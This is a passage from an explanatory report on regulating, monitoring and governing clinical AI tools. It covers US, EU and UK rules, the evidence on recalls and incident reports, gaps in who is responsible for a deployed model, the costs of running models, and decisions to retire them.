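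In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. The main relaxation is for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA had expected exempt software to offer options, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The guidance cannot remove the statute's requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for the advice, so built-in sepsis scores remain open to challenge.

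Congress also exempted software that handles administration or keeps patient records, and a tool that only writes up consultations fits that exemption fairly well. If the same tool starts to suggest diagnoses, it has to meet the four conditions for decision support to stay exempt. The threshold for regulation is lower in England. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England treats a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as a likely medical device and expects its supplier to register it with the regulator.

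### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer identifies a device already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

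For an X-ray tool, those data often come from a test on stored images. The manufacturer seldom has to show that patients do better, so the FDA could clear a tool that prioritises X-rays without a trial like LungIMPACT. A new type of tool with no predicate can go through a more demanding review called De Novo, as Sepsis ImmunoScore did, and then serve as the predicate for later products.

Clearance applies to the device as the FDA reviewed it. The manufacturer can fix small faults without a new clearance, keeping a record of the changes. It needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Retraining can alter every prediction a model makes, so a retrained model may well need a new clearance.

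### Predetermined change control plans

A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get permission for some changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the pass mark and how users will learn of the update
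- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that checks adults' chest X-rays for pneumothorax and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. Its plan allows retraining with images from new brands of scanner. For each new version, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie entirely above 85%, and specificity must meet a similar limit.

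The company retrains the model and tests it on 400 new X-rays that show a pneumothorax. The model detects 360, a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of about 3 points. The lower limit is 87%, so the company can release the new version if specificity also passes. If the company had used only 100 such X-rays and the model had detected 90, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the lower limit would be 84% and the company could not release the new version.

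Suppose the company wants the software to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them. The plan cannot cover this, however well the model performs, because the intended use would change from setting the order in which radiologists read X-rays to reading some in their place. The company would have to apply to the FDA again.

The pass mark for updates should stay fixed. If a plan only required each version to be within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The law similarly requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate for clearance to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one released under the plan.

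### What the FDA expects over a product's life

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers their life cycle from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance in subgroups of patients, and explain how they will detect and respond to a decline in performance. Such guidance is not binding, and a draft carries less weight than a final version. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests it did not consider the question settled.

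Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its decision-support guidance, it withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software. That document had explained how to show that a program's output is clinically valid as well as technically correct.

The binding duties after sale mostly concern reporting harm. A manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. A hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. The FDA can order a surveillance study for certain devices or make monitoring a condition of authorisation, but for most cleared devices there is no general duty to keep measuring accuracy.

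### The end of the federal transparency rule

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), briefly regulated the tools that the FDA does not. ONC certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

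ONC has abolished both requirements in a rule called HTI-5. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the main effective date as 28 December, so the old requirements apply for only a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that certification will no longer include checks on how developers monitor drift. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It removed only 14 and revised seven, but went ahead with its planned cuts to AI transparency requirements.

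ONC argues for removing the labels because clinicians rarely opened them, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the labels mainly serve the hospital staff who choose and oversee tools, and counts of how often clinicians open them don't address that argument. Staff choosing a sepsis model, for example, would want to know before go-live which definition of sepsis its developer had used.

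The FDA cannot fill the gap for a tool it does not regulate. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every model update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but an independent hospital has less power over its EHR vendor.

### Duties in Europe and Great Britain

European law puts more emphasis on routine surveillance. The table compares manufacturers' main duties under European law with those in the United States. Each deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the incident.

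| | US, for most cleared devices | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | Not generally required | Required | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 30 days, or 5 working days if it calls for urgent action | Within 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat | Same as the EU |
| Periodic safety report | Not generally required | Every two years for medium-risk devices, yearly for higher-risk ones | Same as the EU |

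The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an independent company called a notified body must assess the product before sale and audit the manufacturer afterward.

Every manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its device and must use the results to update its risk assessment. It must also report a significant rise in minor incidents or in expected side effects. These reports could in principle expose drift before anyone suffers serious harm. Hugh Harvey, who runs a regulatory consultancy, told a radiology conference that manufacturers depend on hospitals for the data. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* quotes him warning manufacturers that if they fail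 to collect the data, "you risk losing your CE mark", which a device needs for sale in the EU.

A study presented in the same session suggests why the data matter. Researchers in Mainz ran three commercial tools on scans from 152 patients whose lung nodules had been examined in a laboratory. The tools found most of the nodules but differed widely in judging which were cancerous, and in some subgroups they missed 70% to 100% of the cancers. The subgroups were small, and nodules chosen for biopsy are probably harder to judge than most, so these rates would not apply to ordinary screening.

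### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. The manufacturer must control the quality of its training data, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. A hospital that uses the tool must monitor its performance, assign trained staff to oversee it, and keep for at least six months any logs the hospital controls.

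These duties do not yet apply. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament summary gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Medical devices fall under the second date, which is a year later than the original one.

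Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that AI devices keep their high-risk status, but that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for them. If the EU adopts that proposal, some of the AI Act's duties may never apply in their present form to hospital tools.

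The AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. The device rules still apply, however, so a notified body may have to approve the same update.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. New surveillance regulations for Great Britain took effect on 16 June 2025 and brought reporting duties there close to the EU's. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Great Britain's rules on entering the market are older and looser than the EU's. Much of the software that the EU puts in class IIa or above can still be class I in Great Britain, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. Surveillance therefore matters more there,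 because it may be the first time anyone outside the company looks at the evidence.

The government set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to propose a better system. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

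The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. One is staged authorisation, in which a new tool would start in limited use and be allowed wider use as evidence builds up. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to the plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These proposals are not law, and the Commission says the government will respond to them separately.

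Staged authorisation fits the evidence from deployments, because many failures appeared only once a tool ran on live data. It would work only if hospitals measured results during the first stage, but many English trusts with chest X-ray tools were poorly equipped to do that.

### Do the rules catch failing tools?

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 and found that 9.0% of the documents included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. This figure is widely quoted as the share of devices with a surveillance plan, which is a broader category. The share with some kind of plan is probably higher, because some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents. But a hospital choosing a product can see only the public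 documents, and only 46.1% of them gave detailed results of performance studies.

Recalls are a more direct record of failure. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall database. They found that 60 of the devices (6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale had missed problems that users soon ran into.

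Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. This is a reason to require better evidence before sale, but it does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because the devices also differed in type, maker and number of users. A low number of recalls does not by itself show that a device is safe, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the product in use.

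Reports of individual incidents are less informative. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports to the FDA about AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices probably had failures that went unreported.

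The main weakness of these systems is that they rely on someone noticing an incident and connecting it to the device. If the sensitivity of the Tufts sepsis model fell by ten percentage points, the model would miss about 16 patients in every 1,000 stays instead of 13. No single missed case would look unusual to the treating doctor, so nobody would have reason to file a report. Incident reports can reveal a crash or a glaring error, but detecting a gradual decline requires the performance monitoring described earlier.

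### Fixed approvals or free updates?

Some manufacturers and researchers argue that approving a fixed version keeps tools out of date. A new application costs money and takes months, so a manufacturer may save up its improvements or leave a slightly worse model in place. Oravizio's makers locked their model because of European rules. The AI Act gives manufacturers another reason not to update their tools, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless the makers significantly change the design. Yet in the Perth study, retraining every six months nearly halved the error in the bed forecast.

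*Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls periodic updating or retraining essential and proposes combining it with continuous monitoring and a routine way for doctors to report unexpected results to developers. It is a commentary and does not test whether this works. A more radical idea is to approve the company instead of each version of its product. The FDA tried a form of this with nine companies in its Pre-Cert pilot, then concluded in 2022 that it would need new legal powers to adopt it.

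The opposing argument is that an update can harm patients while appearing to be an improvement. The lung-nodule tool whose two versions measured sizes differently shows the risk, as do the simulated models that got worse after retraining. A new version can also improve on average because it does better on adults, while doing worse on the few children who need it.

Frequent updates also make a hospital's own checks less useful. A small hospital may need a year to detect a ten-point fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity. If the supplier releases a new version every quarter, it replaces each version before the hospital can finish testing it.

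People who want tighter control ask for version numbers, advance notice, a retest on a fixed set of cases and a way to go back to the previous version. A change control plan can include all of these, which makes it the most practical compromise. It suits foreseeable changes, such as a new scanner, but cannot cover a fault nobody predicted. For a sepsis model, it would also have to specify how retraining handles patients whom staff treated because of an alert. No study has compared patients' outcomes under locked and regularly updated versions of the same tool, so both sides rely on examples and simulations.

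## Who is responsible for a deployed model, and who pays?

Suppose a hospital's sepsis score starts missing more patients after an EHR upgrade. Nobody notices, even though the three parties involved have all done their jobs. The model's supplier cannot see what happened to the patients, the EHR vendor did not build the model, and the hospital's IT team knows only that scores still arrive on time.

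The table shows a typical division of duties, drawing on guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists and on the 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. The last column gives an assumption that could leave a gap in responsibility.

| Who | Main duties | What they may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Define the intended use, test updates, collect safety data | The hospital will report errors |
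| EHR or imaging-platform vendor | Deliver inputs, display results, keep usage logs | The supplier checks accuracy |
| Hospital IT | Keep data feeds and servers running | Data scientists check the predictions |
| Data scientists | Validate and monitor the model | Clinicians will notice bad predictions |
| Clinical leaders | Decide what the tool is for and whether to stop it | Someone will tell them if it fails |
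| Front-line staff | Interpret each result and report errors | Someone has tested the tool here |

The College wants each department to name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. If one company supplies the model and another supplies the platform, the College also tells departments to ask which of them produces the safety data.

Hospitals often treat the clinician as the final safeguard. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that this works only if clinicians understand how the tool fails, have the time and authority to reject its output, and can work safely without it. Even then, they cannot inspect the training data or detect drift by themselves. The American Medical Association made a similar case in a November 2026 issue brief. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026)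 reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing liability, but its argument is sound for drift because drift is hard to see in one doctor's patients.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A court can decide who pays after a model harms a patient, but that decision does not make anyone responsible for continuing to check the model.

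### The "responsibility vacuum"

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with 21 people: ten clinical informaticists (who manage the data and software that clinicians use), five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and other interviewees. All did some academic research, and all but two were in the United States.

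Nearly all of them knew that models can get worse, and most could describe a specific failure. But hospitals discovered nearly all of these failures by chance or through ad hoc checks. At one institution, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The study found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres.

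Interviewees who were asked who should do the monitoring often named someone else. One computer scientist did not think it was a machine-learning researcher's job, and doubted that hospital IT teams could take it on because old software already overwhelmed them. Another said IT staff were "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch errors to taking every player off a soccer field except the goalkeeper. Nurses may not see a pattern either. If one nurse notices a bad prediction for a middle-aged Muslim woman and a colleague notices a similar one months later, each may dismiss it as a one-off.

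A team that accepts responsibility for a deployed model can still lose the ability to maintain it. One informaticist described training junior engineers who left for better-paid work and took their knowledge of the system with them.

The study describes two incentives behind the vacuum. Hospitals fear being "left behind", so they prioritize new tools over maintaining old ones. They may also benefit from what the researchers call strategic ignorance, because a hospital that doesn't monitor a model may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews directly support the first incentive, but the second is mostly the researchers' interpretation. A simpler explanation is that monitoring costs money every year, and when it works, nothing visibly goes wrong. The sample is too small and too academic to show how common the vacuum is. Stanford is at least one exception, because its monitoring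 plans name who must act on each measurement.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, summarises a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The post does not name the review or its authors, so a reader cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The post's title also goes further than the finding, because a study may leave out oversight that existed, especially if the study ended soon after launch.

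*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, an NHS study, offers firmer evidence from fewer cases. It looked back at how ready two AI deployments had been when they started. Information governance and procurement were more complete than local validation, staff readiness and rules for monitoring or stopping the tool. The researchers did not test whether different assessors would have given the same scores, but the pattern is believable. A hospital usually needs a contract to buy a tool, but it can easily start using one without a rule for when to stop.

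### Local testing at richer and poorer hospitals

Most US hospitals with predictive models say they test them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 62.6% of hospitals using machine learning evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2023, and 70.7% did in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

A hospital that answered "yes" in the national survey that Everson and colleagues analysed may not have run tests on its own patients' data. The question covered data from the respondent's "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could count a test on a larger sister hospital's patients. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2025). He was concerned with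 effects on patients' health, which are much harder to measure than accuracy on past records.

Testing for bias takes more data than testing for accuracy, because each group of patients needs enough cases of its own. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a Stanford audit of a model that identifies patients for advance care planning (discussing what care they would want if they became gravely ill). The team started with 409 judgements by clinicians, but had only 225 cases after matching them to the model's predictions and patients' demographics. The model's positive predictive value was 80% overall, but 29% among Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other". Several other comparisons were inconclusive because fewer than ten patients were available.

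The clearest evidence on differences between richer and poorer hospitals is about which ones have models. Besides the gap between multi-hospital systems and independent hospitals, there is a gap by size. After adjustment for other characteristics, large hospitals were 15.2 percentage points more likely than small ones to use machine learning in the EHR. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8.4 points less likely than other hospitals. Poorer hospitals that have models probably also test them less, because testing needs staff whom many small hospitals lack, but these figures do not show whether they do. One legal expert in the interview study said that developers watch how a model performs at a large academic centre but do not know how it performs at a community centre in southern Idaho. Research has a similar gap. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*,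 the best evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in high-income settings and often in radiology.

### The yearly cost of 20 models

Hospitals have published only some of the costs of running a model, such as the cloud bill for Stanford's shadow run and the price of a search with Duke's chart assistant. Neither figure includes staff costs. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* tracks costs alongside errors and user feedback, and notes that earlier governance frameworks lacked data from real operations.

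The estimate below is therefore an illustration. It assumes that an hour of a data scientist's or engineer's time costs the hospital $100 and an hour of a clinician's time costs $200. The hours are also assumed, although 400 records is close to the number of judgements Stanford collected for its audit.

| Yearly work on one model | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the data feed and testing it after updates | 60 | $6,000 |
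| Monitoring the model and investigating alarms | 50 | $5,000 |
| Clinicians' review of 400 records, at five minutes each | 33 | $6,600 |
| Clinical leaders' reviews and committee meetings | 12 | $2,400 |
| Total | 155 | $20,000 |

Twenty models would cost $400,000 a year. If the hospital also validates five new or heavily updated models each year, and each validation takes 160 hours of data work and 40 hours of clinicians' time, that adds 5 × ($16,000 + $8,000) = $120,000. The yearly total would then be $520,000 and 4,100 hours, or somewhat more than two full-time jobs. If the true hours were half or double these, the total would be $260,000 or just over $1 million. These totals exclude licences, computing and installation.

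It also excludes the time staff spend responding to the tools, which can exceed the time spent maintaining them. A sepsis model that flags 140 of every 1,000 patients would flag 2,800 a year in a hospital with 20,000 annual stays. If each flagged patient generates one alert that takes five minutes to handle, staff would spend 233 hours a year responding to that one model.

Most of the maintenance takes as long in a small hospital as in a large one. Spread over 40,000 stays, $520,000 is $13 per stay. For a hospital with 6,000 stays, it is $87 per stay, which is a good reason to run fewer models. A small hospital could also check low-risk tools less thoroughly, as the Royal College of Radiologists suggests. If 15 of the 20 models each got a quarter of the usual yearly work, the total would drop to $295,000.

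### Who gains financially

A supplier that charges a subscription gets paid whether or not patients benefit. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues that regulation, payment and business models are so poorly connected that AI may raise costs without improving outcomes. Suppliers have little commercial reason to measure how their products perform in real use, and gaps in insurance coverage encourage them to set prices that recover development costs.

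Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cites misaligned financial incentives as one reason for the lack of trials of AI medical devices. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA authorised by December 2025, Lunde could link 34 to registered prospective trials and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The true numbers may be higher, since such a search can miss a trial whose record does not name the product.

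Whether a hospital gains financially from a model depends on how insurers pay the hospital. Suppose a deterioration alert spares a patient one day in intensive care. The hospital keeps the saving if the insurer pays a fixed price per admission. If the insurer pays by the day, the saving goes to the insurer, and the hospital loses income while still paying for the software.

Note-drafting tools pose a similar problem because saving clinicians time does not by itself bring in money. In the study of five academic centres described earlier, clinicians who adopted the tools saw about one extra patient every two weeks. At an assumed $150 a visit, that is $3,450 per clinician over 46 working weeks. A tool that costs more than that needs some other benefit to justify its price. An executive quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *How Are CMIOs Assessing ROI of AI Projects?* would count keeping one clinician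 from leaving as a major return. The executive also worried that safety-net providers, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, would fall behind.

Even tools that hospitals buy to improve their finances have uncertain returns. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* that hospitals' losses from bad debt and write-offs grew despite billions of dollars spent on automation. This is weak evidence that the tools failed, because the losses might have been larger without them.

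### Updating, pausing and retiring a tool

Once monitoring finds a problem, someone has to choose what to do about it, and each choice needs some preparation.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the hospital needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate or retrain | The cause is known and the tool is still useful | Recent cases with confirmed outcomes |
| Pause | The tool may be harming patients and the cause is unclear | A way to work without it |
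| Roll back | The trouble began with an update | Access to the previous version |
| Retire | Few people use the tool, or another does the job better | Someone with the authority to end it |

The breast-screening site whose AI recall rate tripled kept its tool and recalibrated it. In the College's hypothetical case of a missed brain haemorrhage in a child, the department also kept its tool, which worked for adults, but moved every child's head scan to the top of the list. A hospital that pauses a tool should check which tasks staff have stopped doing because of the tool, such as raising the alarm about a bleed they can see.

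Hospitals have also dropped tools entirely. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* gives several examples:

- Baptist Health South Florida ended a virtual navigator meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available.
- FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the supplier had indicated.
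- City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using commercial software for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own.
- Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, gave up separate pilots that were unproven in clinical workflows or that Epic was likely to duplicate.

A year later, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), published on 24 November, listed the navigator among tools that patients had ignored or that Epic had made redundant. It also listed a set of AI cameras at Renown Health in Nevada, meant to help prevent falls. Nebraska Medicine stopped using its tool for compiling a cancer registry earlier, at the pilot stage. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the tool never got much above 80% accuracy.

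No executive in the 2025 examples described a model that was accurate at launch and then got worse. Hospitals can easily notice low use, high cost or a rival product without monitoring, but they can't easily notice a sepsis score slowly losing sensitivity. These retirements are therefore not evidence that hospitals would catch such a decline.

Keeping a weak tool can be reasonable too. John Muir Health in California continued pilots with poor adoption and disappointing results because the suppliers were still making improvements. But a supplier can always promise another improvement, and a hospital could guard against this by setting a target and a deadline before the pilot starts.

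### Contracts, committees and shared services

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. The College's list of questions for suppliers would be easy to turn into contract terms requiring notice of every update, a fresh test afterwards, software versions and error logs for incident reports, and regular figures on failures. A right to cancel is also valuable, as FMOL found. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* reports that Baptist Health in Jacksonville, which is separate from the South Florida system, now expects partners to be explicitly accountable for results. Small hospitals have less power to insist on such terms. Hospitals also still need to test tools locally, whatever the contract says. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, warns buyers that neither market authorisation nor a vendor's own figures are enough to show that a tool is safe in their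 setting.

A committee can decide who owns each model, but it can also slow work down or make blame harder to place. One interviewee in the responsibility study recommended assembling a broad team partly so that its members could "share the blame" if they got it wrong. Duke avoids some of the delay by matching the level of review to the number of people a prompt will reach. Yeh and colleagues describe an arrangement in which clinicians define each task and judge the output, while a central team secures and supports the platform. They argue that good logs may matter more than limits on who can write prompts. Duke has shown that this arrangement can run at scale, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it makes patients safer.

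Accreditation could force hospitals to name someone responsible for a deployed model. An informaticist in the interview study proposed copying the US rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA. These require each laboratory to check even FDA-approved tests locally, appoint a responsible director and accept inspections. The comparison is useful because a test, like a model, may work at Stanford and fail elsewhere. But a laboratory can run a sample with a known answer at any time, whereas a hospital has to wait to learn whether a sepsis prediction was right. Inspections would also add to costs that already burden small hospitals most. Errors can still go undetected under laboratory rules, as the six months of wrong laboratory results suggest.

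Voluntary guidance is cheaper. A representative of the Coalition for Health AI, which helps health systems evaluate and govern AI, told HealthTech (2026) that organisations do best when they adopt shared practices for transparency and monitoring before expanding their use of AI. This is the impression of a group that promotes such practices, and hospitals that adopt them may do better for other reasons, such as having more money.

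Shared monitoring services like FAMOS let hospitals pool engineers and compare results. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that regional platforms could help NHS trusts that lack software for large-scale audits. But in the 20-model example, a free service that did all the routine monitoring would save only $100,000 of the $520,000. The hospital would still have to maintain its data feeds, review records and act on the alarms.

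Registries are the cheapest option, but they also do the least. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The rule does not cover software for ultrasound or MRI, which don't use ionising radiation. The College also runs a national registry, and a department that finds a fault can use it to locate and warn other trusts with the same product. Departments join voluntarily, so the registry may miss some of those trusts, and it does not record how well the tools work.
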